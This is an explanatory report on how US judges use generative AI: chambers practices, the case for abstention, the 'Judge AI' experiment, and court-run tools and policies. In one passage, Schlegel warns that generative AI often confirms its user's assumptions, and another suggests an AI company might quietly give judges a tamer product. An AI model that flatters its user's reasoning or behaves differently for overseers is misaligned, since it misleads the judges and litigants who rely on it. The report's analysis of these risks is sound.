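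Rodriguez then tried the tool on drafting, after he had published his own ruling on the same claims. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* reports that the ruling ran to 130 pages. He asked for findings on a single free-speech claim, about a limit on paid canvassing in the presence of mail-in ballots. The model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote 1,685 document summaries and used them to produce a 12-page answer, of which two or three pages were relevant. The rest covered other parts of the law and some parties who had left the case. He got much better results from a second prompt that dropped the legal questions, named the plaintiffs and set out the facts he wanted. The new ten-page answer had specific examples, such as a retirees' group that had stopped accepting invitations to set up tables while mail ballots were out.

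Rodriguez concluded that AI could not yet write substantive orders. The model he used is long out of date, so his test is a poor guide to what AI can draft today. It also provides little evidence of time savings. He had clerks and interns time themselves while they summarized testimony, and he reports that they took much longer than the usual hour for 25 pages. But he gives no total and does not count the time spent checking the tool's work.

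### Braswell's sandwich

Braswell calls her method a sandwich. She does her own thinking first, then uses AI, then verifies with traditional research tools. She told Justin Smith that a judge who starts with AI may follow it "down a slanted path" without realizing it, rely on it too much, and later struggle to tell which ideas were their own.

Braswell controls AI most tightly when she uses it for questions of procedure. *Reimagining justice* (Butler, 2026) describes a dedicated project to which she uploaded the federal civil rules, her district's local rules and its standing orders. She told the tool to answer only when a rule supported the answer, to cite the rule every time, and to say when it couldn't answer. A model can fail to follow such instructions, but she can check an answer in seconds by reading the rule.

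Braswell keeps her work and personal accounts separate and takes identifying details out of her prompts, so that the tool gets only a general description of the case. Her clerks may not upload sensitive information or hand core functions to AI. Even without names, unusual facts can identify a case, and leaving out details makes the tool's help more generic.

She also uses AI to put legal language into plain words for people without lawyers, such as when she has 15 minutes at a hearing to explain something complicated. In every case with a self-represented litigant, she offers a plain-language summary of her written decisions, but she doesn't use AI to draft those.

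Before technical experts testify, Braswell asks AI for a primer and tells it to act as a particular kind of expert. This seems to conflict with her own test of risk. She considers a task low-risk when she knows the subject well enough to spot a mistake and high-risk when her knowledge is thin, and she wants a primer because her knowledge is thin. The primer may also contain facts that the parties haven't seen, a risk the 2025 guidelines warn about. In her favor, she doesn't ask the AI the questions the expert is there to answer, and she then hears the expert in open court, where a mistake in the primer has a fair chance of being exposed.

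### What staff must tell the judge

Schlegel told Smith and Sanders that his court requires staff to tell their judge when they have used AI. EDRM's *Chambers Guidance* has a similar rule for drafts and summaries, and recommends keeping the prompts and outputs in chambers files.

The New Jersey intern's secret use of ChatGPT is the obvious reason for such a rule. A judge who knows that AI wrote a summary can go back to the documents it summarizes. She can also ask how much of the record the clerk has read, because a clerk who has read only the AI summary can't vouch for it.

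The rule works only if staff disclose their AI use, and the New Jersey intern had already broken a ban. Still, staff are more likely to admit using AI if the judge allows it, which is partly why Braswell lets her team use it and talk about it openly. Like a ban, the rule also leaves unclear what counts as using AI, because ordinary research tools contain it. A judge who hears "I used AI" about every memo will soon stop paying attention, so a clerk would do better to explain what the AI did, for instance that it summarized the depositions but not the briefs. Schlegel's ten phases include no step for disclosure, though a judge could easily add a line to his checklist.

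Schlegel also dislikes the phrase "human in the loop" because it suggests that any human can do the checking. Giving an inexperienced lawyer or judge a powerful AI tool, he says, is like giving a 16-year-old the keys to a Porsche. He worries more about younger users than older ones because they may know the software well but the law less well. This is a problem for chambers, where the people most likely to use AI are recent graduates and student interns.

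### Where the three differ

They differ most over first drafts. Braswell has the simplest position: AI does not draft opinions in her chambers, evaluate evidence or recommend outcomes.

Schlegel's position is harder to pin down. In his framework, the tool prepares an initial draft once the court has taken a position, yet he told Smith and Sanders that "I'm not a first draft guy". The two are mostly consistent because his view depends on the length of the ruling. He accepts AI drafts of routine administrative orders, and of very short rulings for which the judge supplies the outcome, the facts and the law. The supermarket ruling would qualify. For a 30-page opinion, he wants the judge to write the first draft and struggle with the ideas, because she will be drawn toward whatever is already on the page. He never wants a judge to upload the briefs and just ask for a draft. By contrast, he told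 The Geek in Review that AI writes the first drafts of his newsletter articles and that he spends half an hour editing each one.

Rodriguez seems to have changed his practice. In *Judging AI* he wrote that he did not use generative AI to draft orders he would file, and would not for the time being. Wu reports that by April 2026 Rodriguez sometimes had AI draft a ruling after he had decided the case, in areas of law he knew especially well. The most likely explanation is better tools, since he had written in *Judging AI* that new products might produce something closer to a finished ruling.

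Much of the founders' caution about drafting came from the limits of the tools in 2025. Rodriguez found the AI's legal analysis superficial, and Schlegel worried that commercial products lost track of long records. Better models weaken both objections, but they don't address Schlegel's worry, which Braswell shares, about judges starting from an AI draft instead of a blank page. If judges work out what they think by writing, a good AI draft is a bigger problem than a bad one because it gives the judge less reason to start over.

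The founders also differ on when to start using AI. Schlegel's first rule is not to use it until the judge has read the file and has a sense of direction, and Braswell agrees. Rodriguez usually begins preparing for a hearing with the AI timeline. He says he also does his own preparation and treats the tool as "an extra set of eyes". A list of dates is about as neutral as a summary can be, but the one he sees early in his preparation still leaves out some events.

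Rodriguez would rather trust individual judges than court administrators to choose tools. Schlegel is more cautious. In *The Pragmatic Court, Part 2*, an essay that Practice Source reposted, he tells judges not to decide alone which tools are safe, and to talk to their court's technologists and security staff first.

### The line between support and decision

All three founders rely on a distinction between supporting a decision and making one. The distinction is clear enough in extreme cases, such as fixing a judge's spelling or asking Grok which parent should get custody, but most of what the founders do with AI is somewhere in between.

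A summary can affect a decision through what it leaves out. Rodriguez's article includes an example of this, though he doesn't remark on it. He had an intern and Merlin each describe curbside voting, in which election workers bring the ballot out to voters who can't easily enter the polling place. The intern noted that the process could take upwards of 45 minutes. Merlin's answer was longer and drew on more witnesses, but it gave no duration. It said that election workers in Harris County are trained in curbside voting and that the security is comparable to voting inside. In a lawsuit over a voting law, the 45 minutes might matter much more than the training.

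Rodriguez acknowledges that the comparison wasn't fair. The intern covered one witness on one day, while Merlin had the whole record. One missing fact can't show that AI summaries are worse than human ones, but it illustrates why citations don't protect against omissions. Rodriguez's staff could have clicked on every link in Merlin's answer and confirmed every sentence without learning about the 45 minutes, because only someone who already knew the testimony could notice the gap.

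In *You Already Know How to Do This*, Schlegel praises a UK tribunal judge who used AI in a tax case to summarize the parties' submissions and pull out key facts. The judge reviewed and edited the result, and disclosed the AI use in the ruling. Schlegel calls this use narrow and responsible, which seems right, but it was narrow only because the judge checked the summary against what the parties had argued.

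Rodriguez's successful second prompt gives reason to doubt that an AI draft is safer when the judge orders it after choosing the outcome. He asked for "factual conclusions showing how" the canvassing restriction had limited the plaintiffs' speech, and the tool found examples. This did no harm because he had already ruled, and he admits that he had to build some of his own judgments into the prompt. A judge who used the same prompt in a live case would get a persuasive draft that left out most of the other side's evidence, including any that might have changed her mind.

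Judges sometimes change their minds at this stage, when a reason that seemed sound in conversation proves weak once written down. Amy Cyphert, a law professor at West Virginia University, asked in the webinar that Butler describes whether people lose a cognitive benefit when they stop writing for themselves. She was worried about young lawyers, but the question applies equally to judges.

Supporters of judicial AI use usually reply that law clerks have always drafted for judges. *The horror isn't AI, it's what we're doing without it*, in the Daily Journal, argues that clerks and staff attorneys write bench memos and tentative rulings every day, judges revise and sign them, and nobody calls that an abdication. Schlegel similarly tells judges that if they have worked with a law clerk, they already know how to work with AI.

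But a good clerk who finds a flaw in the judge's reasoning will tell her. Schlegel warns in *When the Tool Shapes the Thinking* that generative AI often confirms its user's assumptions, which can make lawyers better advocates but judges worse decision-makers. If he is right, AI is unlike a good clerk when a judge most needs help, which is when her reasoning is flawed. Some clerks also flatter their judges, and a judge can ask an AI tool to attack her reasoning, but she is least likely to think of asking when she feels sure.

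Using AI to draft questions for a hearing is easier to defend. Goddard asks AI what a judge should ask the parties in technical cases, and told the ABA Journal that some of the suggestions are "junk" but that they help her think. She can discard the bad suggestions, and if a question she asks rests on a mistake, the lawyers can correct her in open court.

The main risk with such questions is slant. A judge who asks AI for the weaknesses in the plaintiff's argument, but never asks the same about the defendant's, will give the plaintiff a harder hearing. The slant can also come from the tool. Braswell says that a tool asked for the legal framework in an employment discrimination case may lean toward employers, because larger firms publish more and the defense side writes more of the articles. Rodriguez suspected something similar in the voting case, where the tool applied the legal test that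 the plaintiffs preferred. He chose the same test, but he thinks the tool may have picked it because the plaintiffs had filed more briefs. Neither judge has tested these explanations. Braswell tries to counter slant by asking for contrary views or by telling the tool to ask her follow-up questions before it answers.

In *The prepared judge*, Butler (2026) draws a stricter line than the founders usually do. Butler writes that a judge who asks AI which party has the stronger argument has delegated a task she should have kept. Schlegel's prompts stay just inside this line, because he asks for the best argument on each side without asking which is better. In practice the difference may be small, because if the tool writes a strong paragraph for the store and a weak one for the shopper, the judge has received an opinion she didn't ask for on who should win.

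The hardest cases are those in which the AI makes no error. Many legal questions have more than one lawful answer, such as whether a party had good cause for missing a deadline. In *The art of judging in the era of AI*, Schwartz (2026), herself a judge, describes a problem she calls "discretion flattening". An AI tool may state the law correctly, summarize the facts fairly and recommend a reasonable result, but its tidy analysis can still make that result look inevitable. By the time the judge reads it, the tool has already weighed the factors she was supposed to weigh. Checking the citations won't reveal the problem, because they are all correct. Schwartz grants that a forceful brief or bench memo can have the same effect, but thinks that people give extra weight to advice from a machine.

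Braswell has come close to the same view. In *Invisible Judgments*, she wrote that every ruling rests on small, unnoticed judgments about framing and assumptions, and that badly designed AI can make them even harder to notice. Choosing which facts go into a summary is one of those judgments, so on her account even support work involves some judging. That makes it hard to classify tasks as safe or unsafe by name. What the judge already knows when she sees the output probably matters more. A judge who has read the file and reached a tentative view can notice that the tool has left out a witness or a second reasonable outcome, while one who starts with the summary may not know that anything is missing.

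## The case for keeping generative AI out of judging

Several judges and scholars argued in 2026 that courts should keep generative AI out of the work that leads to a ruling. If a judge can't tell what an AI summary has left out, the simplest remedy is not to use it. Arthur Gilbert, a retired California appellate justice who still fills in on the state's Court of Appeal, listed AI among the things he dislikes, along with dishonesty and sloppy writing, in *'The horror! The horror!'* (2026). Kelley, a sitting California trial judge, sided with Gilbert in a letter, *Does the future of judging look like Billings Learned Hand* (2026). Kralik wrote in *Keep humans on the bench* that news of an AI pilot in his old court in Los Angeles had "jolted" him out of a quiet retirement. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told Wu that judges "can't gamble with a technology that is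 not fully understood".

Few of these critics want to ban AI from the courthouse. In *The horror of misunderstanding*, Gilbert (2026) granted that it is useful and said his concern was overreliance. The most defensible version of their view is that courts may use AI for scheduling and spellcheck, but not for reading or summarizing the record, researching the law or drafting the ruling.

### A hearing from a person

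One argument for abstention concerns what courts owe the people who appear in them:

1. A court can take away someone's money, children or liberty without their consent.
2. In return, it owes them a fair process as well as a sound result. They are entitled to put their case to someone impartial who considers it.
3. Considering a case is something a person does. A language model can produce the text of a ruling without anyone having considered anything.
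4. So a litigant who gets a machine's ruling has lost something, even if a careful judge would have ruled the same way.

The second step is fairly uncontroversial. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) likewise bases a ruling's legitimacy on both the quality of the reasoning and the fairness of the process, including the right to be heard. The argument depends mostly on the third step. Paar (2026), in *Justice Not Found*, accepts that AI output "sounds like a judge" but denies that AI can effectively take on the role. Gilbert (2026), in *Enough is enough or alternative intent*, lists empathy, listening and patience among the qualities AI can't replace.

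A Los Angeles judge made the same objection anonymously in CalMatters' *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (2026). Two colleagues had told a lunch meeting that Learned Hand, an AI tool for judges that the court was testing, might one day help with petitions from prisoners who say racial bias tainted their convictions. The judge said this "dehumanizes the whole process". The court replied that its contract permits such use but that no such work has begun.

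JAIC's founders and most court systems with an AI policy accept this argument as far as decisions go. New York bars judges from using AI to render decisions, according to Law360's *NY State Courts Release AI Rules For Judges, Staff*, and the federal judiciary's interim guidance cautions against delegating "core judicial functions", as The Volokh Conspiracy reported. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2026) quotes Chief Justice John Roberts's prediction that human judges "will be around for a while" and his equally confident prediction that AI will significantly affect judicial work, particularly in trial courts. The main dispute is over whether judges can hand some of their other work to AI without handing over part of the decision.

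Litigants can't see where a judge drew that line. Edith Jones, a judge on the federal Fifth Circuit, raised this problem in February 2026 in an appeal from one of Rodriguez's rulings on the Texas election law. She noted in a footnote that he had told the Wall Street Journal about using AI in an election case, though she was unsure whether it was this one. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026) reprints the passage in which she wrote that the public must not "perceive that federal judges outsource our judgment to AI tools".

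It was almost certainly the same case, since Rodriguez had named it in his 2025 article. eDiscovery Today's *David Horrigan Highlights the Erroneous Thinking of a Luddite Judge* (2026) defends him by saying that he ran the evidence through AI only after his chambers had finished the work. Its author and Horrigan, the journalist he cites, both disclose professional ties to Rodriguez. The defense is accurate about the drafting test, but Rodriguez also wrote that he had used an AI summary as "a launching point to locate the relevant evidence", so Jones's description of AI as an "adjunct" to his work was reasonable. Defending what Rodriguez did also only partly answers the worry about what the public will believe. But if mistaken beliefs were enough to rule out a practice, judges would have to give up many of their other practices too.

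Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, answered Gilbert from the litigant's side. In the Daily Journal, she described a prisoner whose motion has waited two years "because nobody has the time to read it." No person has heard him either. Her example is a strong reply to anyone who compares AI with an ideal judge, but AI helps the prisoner only if the judge uses the time it saves to read his motion rather than a summary of it.

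### Starting from someone else's analysis

Opponents also argue that support work can't be kept separate from deciding. People tend to stay close to the first analysis they see, even when they mean to question it, and a judge who starts from a summary can't correct for what it left out. An AI tool that selects the facts for her has therefore already done some of the deciding, even if everyone calls its work preparation.

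The Los Angeles judge feared that colleagues would treat an AI-generated tentative ruling as a reference point and "get stuck to that initial analysis." Rodriguez concedes that a judge may unintentionally become "anchored" to what the AI produced.

Schlegel and Braswell's rule that judges should read the file first works in principle, but it uses up much of the time AI was supposed to save. The overloaded judges in McCormack's column don't have time to do this, and if they did, they would have much less need for an AI summary. The judges with the strongest case for using AI are therefore the most likely to skip the safeguard.

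McCormack also defends AI by comparing it with law clerks. The comparison is fair for a single case but weaker across many. A clerk with a blind spot affects one judge's cases, often for a year or two. Learned Hand told Wu that trial courts in ten states were using its product, so a blind spot in such a tool could affect thousands of litigants in the same way.

### Learning to judge by writing

Kelley ties the legitimacy of a decision to a human being's reasoning in writing, and Gilbert worries about the craft itself. Both concerns rest on the idea that writing exposes weak reasons, which a judge who only edits a fluent draft may miss. Clerks learn to spot such reasons by drafting opinions and watching a judge critique them. If AI writes the drafts, clerks, some of whom will become judges, get less practice. The founders' main safeguard is an experienced person who notices what is wrong,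 and on this view widespread AI drafting would gradually reduce the number of people who can do that.

The founders' side takes the risk of deskilling seriously. Butler, reporting on a webinar with Braswell, lists "cognitive deskilling" among the deeper risks of AI in courts. McCormack is less worried. She writes that judges "didn't sign up for the position to hone their craft" and that many already edit drafts their clerks have written. If so, AI drafting would mainly take practice away from the clerks, who are still learning, rather than from those judges.

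Goddard, the California magistrate judge, would train young lawyers rather than ban the tools. She told Bloomberg Government that incoming student externs belong to a generation that "learned how to write using generative AI". A ban can't undo how they learned, but it might make their few months in chambers one of the only times they have to write a legal argument unaided.

Nobody can settle this claim yet, because it concerns skills that people build over a career, and chambers have had generative AI tools for only a few years.

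### Choices made at AI companies

A company that builds a language model decides what text to train it on, which answers to reward and what standing instructions to give it. These choices affect what the model writes about the meaning of a word or the importance of a fact, and the company discloses only some of them. When a judge relies on that output, the company's choices influence the ruling, and the parties have no practical way to examine them or challenge them on appeal.

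The argument is most concrete when judges use AI to interpret legal texts. Kevin Newsom, a judge on the federal Eleventh Circuit, has suggested that language models might help judges work out what words ordinarily mean. In The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026), Daniel Ho of Stanford objected to the "mistaken assumption" that ChatGPT or Claude is "a lookup engine for American English". Ho and Martin write that ChatGPT overused the word "delve" because much of the data from a late stage of its training came from workers in Nigeria and Kenya, where the word is more common. Overusing "delve" is harmless, but a similar skew in a word that a statute depends on could change the outcome of a case, and a judge would have little reason to suspect it.

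Shlomo Klapper, who founded Learned Hand, doesn't claim that his product is free of bias. He told CalMatters that "we can test it", which he considers an advantage over human judges. He has a point, since nobody can have the same judge decide a case repeatedly with one fact changed. But as of late May 2026, his company had not published its test results.

*Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman 2026) offers better evidence for using AI to interpret legal texts. Critics of Arbel and Hoffman's earlier work had argued that no experiment could show whether an AI reading of a legal text was correct, because nobody knows the right answer. So Arbel and Hoffman took real contracts, hid a term that the parties had negotiated, and asked people and models to predict it. Laypeople recovered the hidden term about half the time, practicing lawyers 59 percent of the time, and the models 88 percent of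 the time. Models with different training mostly gave the same answers, which suggests that each company's private choices mattered less than critics feared, at least on this task.

Agreement among models is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies train on much of the same text. The models' accuracy also dropped to around 60 percent when the parties had agreed on something unusual. That was still higher than every human group's accuracy, but it suggests that the models are biased toward standard terms, which would hurt a party who had bargained for an exception. Ho and Martin also worry about hidden choices, but unlike the abstainers, they want courts to test models across companies, versions and prompts before relying on them.

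### The "Judge AI" experiment

Posner's own research complicates his warning about gambling. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had earlier given to 31 US federal judges and 91 law students.

Spamann and Klöhn adapted the appeal from a real prosecution at the international war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court has convicted a military leader of aiding crimes by an army he helped to supply. He argues on appeal that the prosecution had to prove he "specifically directed" his help toward the crimes. Some participants received a precedent that does not require this proof, so the conviction should be upheld, and others received one that does, so it should be overturned. Spamann and Klöhn also varied whether the defendant was remorseful and had worked for reconciliation after the war, or was unrepentant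 and mocked the tribunal. His character was supposed to be legally irrelevant, although Posner and Saran acknowledge that a judge might treat remorse as a clue to what he had intended.

Posner and Saran ran each of the four versions 25 times. The table shows the share of decisions that upheld the conviction. The percentages are calculated from the rates, gaps and effects the two report, and may be off by a percentage point or two.

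| Precedent favors | Defendant | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upholding | Sympathetic | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Upholding | Unsympathetic | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Overturning | Sympathetic | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Overturning | Unsympathetic | 72% | 88% | 61% |

Most of the difference between the model and the judges is in the top row, where precedent supported convicting a sympathetic man. The model upheld the conviction every time, while most of the judges overturned it.

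Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o followed precedent more closely than the judges did. The model upheld fewer convictions when precedent favored overturning them than when it favored upholding them, whereas the judges upheld more. But the model still upheld about three-quarters of the convictions that precedent favored overturning. Posner and Saran suspect it is biased toward upholding convictions, perhaps because appeals courts usually uphold them. The judges' results are also uncertain, because only about eight judges decided each version and each had only an hour.

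A supporter of AI can say that the model did what judges are supposed to do by giving weight to the law and not to the defendant's character. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, so a reader could not have known that it mattered. In a later experiment about a car accident, neither the applicable law nor sympathy measurably affected the decisions of 61 judges, while most of the models responded to the law.

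Posner and Saran lean toward the view that the model was a worse judge than the human judges, because it decided like the students and few people would choose students over experienced judges. In their view, judges sometimes bend rules to avoid bad results, and this is part of what makes them good at the job. The inference is weaker than they suggest, because students could be worse than judges at most things and still be better at ignoring a defendant's manner. Posner and Saran also admit that there is no objective standard for who decided the appeal correctly, so the result can't settle whether judges should bend rules at all.

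This is still awkward for abstainers, because they value a judge's response to the person in front of her, and here that response looks a lot like unacknowledged favoritism. Posner and Saran themselves would consider letting AI resolve some low-stakes, mechanical disputes, with human judges reviewing the results.

The reruns give abstainers more support. Twelve of the 14, mostly on newer models, produced results closer to the students' than to the judges'. Both exceptions used GPT-4.1, whose decisions moved with the precedent at one randomness setting and against it at another. A litigant would have no way to know which setting a court's software used. JAIC's founders don't propose to let a model decide appeals, so the experiment doesn't test their position directly. But a judge who asks for a draft before making up her mind would start from whatever leaning the model and its settings produce.

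### Bans in practice

Some judges, including Neals, have already banned generative AI in whole or in part. About a fifth of the federal judges in a survey that Ho and Martin cite formally prohibit AI. Steele (2026) reports in *'Read The Cases'* that a federal judge in Connecticut bars his law clerks from using it for anything involving legal research and bars his interns from using it at all. The stricter rule for interns, who have the least experience, fits the argument about learning to write.

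California lets each court decide whether to ban generative AI. The Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025) required any state court that did not prohibit the technology to adopt a policy by December 15, 2025. An official comment confirms that courts "may entirely prohibit" it, or allow only certain tools or tasks. The definition of generative AI includes systems that draw on proprietary databases, so a full ban would presumably cover the AI features in Westlaw and Lexis as well as ChatGPT. Law360's *Where Calif. State Courts Landed On Generative AI Use Rules* (2026) found that most of the 58 superior courts had decided to allow generative AI.

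California's mandatory rules do not cover the work that abstainers care about most, which is deciding cases. A court's policy must cover staff, but it must cover judges only for tasks outside their "adjudicative role". When deciding cases, judges have separate guidelines, under which they should verify AI material, keep confidential information out of public systems and consider disclosing AI use to the public. Those guidelines do not advise judges against asking a chatbot who should win. New York's ban on AI decisions covers this, but courts there can still use approved tools for summaries and drafts.

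The usual objection to a ban is that it doesn't stop people from using AI. The New Jersey intern used ChatGPT despite two bans. Ho and Martin point out that a curious judge or clerk can open a model on a personal device, and that even a Google search now returns AI-written answers. A clerk who uses a model secretly may put case material into a consumer product without the protections of a court contract.

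This is a good argument against relying on a ban alone, but a weaker one for permitting AI, because staff can also break the rules that come with permission. A judge also works with only a handful of people every day, so it is easier for a judge than for a large employer to explain a ban, ask staff how they did their research and notice when a memo doesn't sound like its author.

Ho and Martin also argue that courts that don't use AI will fall behind litigants and struggle to scrutinize AI-assisted work. A ban limited to pending cases would largely avoid this problem, since judges could still experiment with AI on closed ones.

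## The case for court-run AI tools, training and policies

A judge who experiments only on closed cases can buy her own AI subscription for about $20 a month, on terms that the company wrote and can change. She can't negotiate over what happens to her prompts, she probably can't tell whether a product is secure, and nobody has to train her or her staff. Colleagues at a JAIC pop-in may give her good advice, but they can't sign a contract for her. Some people therefore argue that court systems should supply the tools, train judges and staff to use them, and set the rules.

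### A playground for judges

Ho and Martin made a detailed proposal of this kind in August 2026, a month after speaking to federal judges at the D.C. Circuit's judicial conference. The question they heard most often there was whether and how courts should use AI themselves. They proposed a "playground", a secure site where judges and court staff could try leading models from several companies. The judiciary would run the site, control who logs in and negotiate central contracts for access to the models.

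A judge might start by asking several models a question whose answer she already knows, perhaps from a case she decided last year. She would look at the sources and intermediate steps behind each answer and compare the results with her own research. The site would record the model and version, because a later update could change the answer. Each court would also hold regular sessions where judges and clerks could describe useful methods, unexpected failures and how much work checking took.

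The contracts matter at least as much as the software. Ho and Martin want them to:

- stop companies from training models on judges' material or keeping any of it;
- restrict which company employees can see prompts;
- rule out advertising and profiling based on a judge's account;
- require notice of security incidents and of significant changes to a model.

Personal accounts offer few of these protections. A judge can stop the company from training on her chats, as Schlegel tells users of $20 subscriptions to do, but the company may still keep them to check for abuse or to personalize her account. If she were hearing a copyright suit against that company and asked its chatbot about the case, the defendant would have a record on its servers of which arguments trouble her.

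Ho and Martin also worry that a company could give judges a tamer product than it gives everyone else. They compare this to Uber, which identified police regulators and showed them cars that didn't exist. They give no example of an AI company treating judges this way, but a judge with a personal account would be unlikely to notice.

They also oppose bans, mainly because courts would end up knowing less about AI than the litigants in front of them. They object to relying only on Westlaw and Lexis because those products lag behind. Judges know both products well, and both come with huge legal libraries, but new abilities, such as planning a search, downloading documents and writing code to analyze them, have usually appeared first in general-purpose models. In one comparison, Westlaw's AI survey tool found less than half as many federal crimes as Google's Gemini Deep Research and made up 121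 provisions. Ho isn't a disinterested reviewer, since he directs the Stanford lab that built its own statute-searching tool. But judges would struggle to find a better comparison, and courts have good reason to run their own tests, because the owners of Westlaw and Lexis have opted out of some outside efforts to benchmark their products.

Stanford already has an AI playground, and it is fairly cheap to run. Stanford staff lightly modified LibreChat, an open-source chat interface, and launched it without a dedicated AI team. Running it now takes one or two full-time engineers, a part-time employee and some contractors. The models cost tens of thousands of dollars a month for nearly 40,000 students, faculty and staff, or between 25 cents and $2.50 a person.

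A court would probably pay more per person. Many of those 40,000 people presumably use the site rarely or never, whereas a law clerk who uses an AI agent on 5,000 pages of transcript can run up a significant bill. Courts would also need tighter security than a university needs for coursework.

Ho and Martin suggest allowing only public records at first. This would protect sealed material, but it wouldn't keep out pending cases, because most of their filings are public. Ho and Martin also say the judiciary doesn't have to choose yet which legal tasks AI should perform. But a court that opened a playground would immediately have to decide whether judges may use it on the cases in front of them.

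### New Jersey, Los Angeles and Cook County

New Jersey's state courts already run their own AI tool. They began exploring generative AI in 2023 and, according to Law360, built a system that uses a publicly available language model inside the judiciary's protected network. Only authenticated court users can access it, and they upload internal documents and ask questions about them. It grew from 11 users in a pilot in early 2025 to more than 2,000 by about mid-2026. Administrators invite every user to a virtual training session and travel around the state to teach in person.

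The 2,000 users come from courts across the state and may include many more staff than judges. The number doesn't measure how often they use the tool or whether it saves them time. The New Jersey Judiciary's principles allow judges and their staff to use AI "only for select purposes", such as gathering and organizing information at a preliminary stage. Rodriguez's timelines would easily qualify, but an AI-drafted ruling of the kind Schlegel accepts might not.

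The tool is also available only in the state court system. Neals, whose intern secretly used ChatGPT in 2025, sits in a federal court in New Jersey, so his chambers presumably had no access to it.

The Los Angeles County Superior Court, the country's largest trial court, bought a product instead. In February 2026 it gave about six civil judges access to Learned Hand, which summarizes motions and drafts tentative rulings. The software can match a judge's style using samples of her writing, according to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026). Learned Hand runs on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, LAist reports. The legal journalist Bob Ambrogi lists the Michigan Supreme Court among the company's other users.

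The pilot will run into early 2027. The Pulitzer Center reports that the contract is worth roughly $314,000 and includes a roadmap for testing the tool in criminal, family and probate cases. That is a little over $50,000 for each of the first six judges, though the price also covers the wider tests. Riverside County, also in Southern California, is trying the same product under a $10,000 agreement, mostly to help the court's attorneys draft research memos for judges.

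A court with a contract can hold the company responsible when the tool goes wrong, which a judge with a personal subscription can't really do. But the contract isn't evidence that the tool is accurate. Unless the company privately showed the court its unpublished test results, judges in the pilot were relying on their own checks.

The Illinois Supreme Court's AI policy took effect on January 1, 2025. It authorizes AI use that meets legal and ethical standards and tells courts not to discourage it, 2Civility reports. But about a year and a half later, Law360 found that nobody had cleared Cook County's judges to use AI tools, and that their court had given them no training or guidance.

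The judges still had to deal with other people's use of AI. Patton said her colleagues were seeing filings, mostly from people without lawyers, that contained errors and invented facts. Some of these judges have no law clerk to go through the papers. "We're getting inundated with this paperwork," she said. The Chicago Bar Association, which she led at the time, was offering its members resources on AI, while the court offered its judges none.

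### Interim guidance for federal judges

The Administrative Office set up an AI task force in 2025 and sent interim guidance to all federal courts on July 31 of that year. The guidance isn't public, but the Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025) summarized it in a letter to Grassley. The guidance tells judges and staff to verify everything an AI tool produces and to take extreme care when using one on novel legal questions. It reminds them that they and the people who approve the tools are accountable for the result. It also suggests that they consider whether to disclose their use of AI, and that courts consider defining which tasks a locally approved tool may be used for.

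Most of this is advice, and it leaves the choice of tools to individual courts. A federal judge would have to ask her own district whether she may upload a sealed exhibit to a particular product.

By September 2026, nothing permanent had replaced the July 2025 guidance. Sidney Thomas, the federal appeals judge who leads the 24-member task force, said it had identified more than 60 issues and prepared 30 recommendations, including that guidance. He expected more within the next year, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Reuters report. These would then go to the Judicial Conference, the federal courts' policymaking body. The AI ban in Neals's chambers lasts until permanent guidance arrives, so it may remain in force for some time.

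Thomas's examples of AI already used in the federal courts were mostly clerical. People without lawyers filed 49 percent of the Ninth Circuit's appeals the year before, many of them handwritten, and the court uses AI to turn the handwriting into readable text. The Fifth, Sixth and Ninth Circuits use AI to check tens of thousands of appeal documents against local procedural and technical rules. Jeffrey Sutton, a Sixth Circuit judge, explained that the software lets the clerk's office tell people what to fix and refile, and that it doesn't reject anyone's appeal.

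Courts can defend central tools most easily for jobs like transcribing handwriting, because the task is much the same in every case and a person can compare the typed text with the original. A summary of a contested record is much harder to check.

### State policies and training

California requires courts that allow generative AI to have a policy, but it leaves most of the decisions to the courts. The Judicial Council of California approved the rule on July 18, 2025, and it took effect that September, as scheduled in the council's *Judicial Branch Administration* (2025). Clough (2025) reports in *California Courts Set AI Rules Allowing Flexibility For Judges* that the head of the council's AI task force praised the flexibility this gave courts.

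The task force also wrote a model policy so that courts wouldn't have to draft one from scratch. Courts could adopt it, adapt it to their own operations or write something else, according to the Judicial Council of California's *AI Task Force Workstreams* (2025). This flexibility makes sense in a state whose courts range from Los Angeles to rural counties with a few judges. But a written policy doesn't give a small court a secure tool or anyone to teach its staff.

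The council doesn't offer judges AI training, and its rule didn't address the subject, so training requirements in California vary by county. Law360 found that the Contra Costa, Calaveras, San Francisco and Santa Clara courts had made training mandatory. The Los Angeles court has a training program but didn't include it in its written rules.

A consultant at NCSC told Law360 in June 2026 that the organization knew of no state court system that required AI training for judges. New York seems to be an exception. Law360 had earlier reported that the state's interim policy of October 2025 requires initial and continuing training for all judges and limits them to approved tools. According to the New York State Unified Court System's *Chief Administrative Judge Zayas Unveils Policy for AI Use* (2025), the policy covers every court function and device.

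Michele Neitz, who founded a law and technology center at San Francisco Law School, told Law360 that courts do litigants "a disservice" when they introduce AI without proper training. She acknowledged that compulsory courses are a lot to ask of judges with backlogs. Requiring a short course before a judge gets access to a tool seems a reasonable compromise, since only judges who want to use AI would have to take it.

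Judges whose courts offer no AI training can take NCSC's free course, AI Literacy for Courts, which is probably the one Rodriguez recommends. According to the State Justice Institute's *AI Literacy Curriculum Assists Judges, Court Personnel in Implementing AI Responsibly*, the course has more than 20 resources, including videos, webinars and quiz questions, and separate tracks for judges, staff attorneys, interpreters and other roles.

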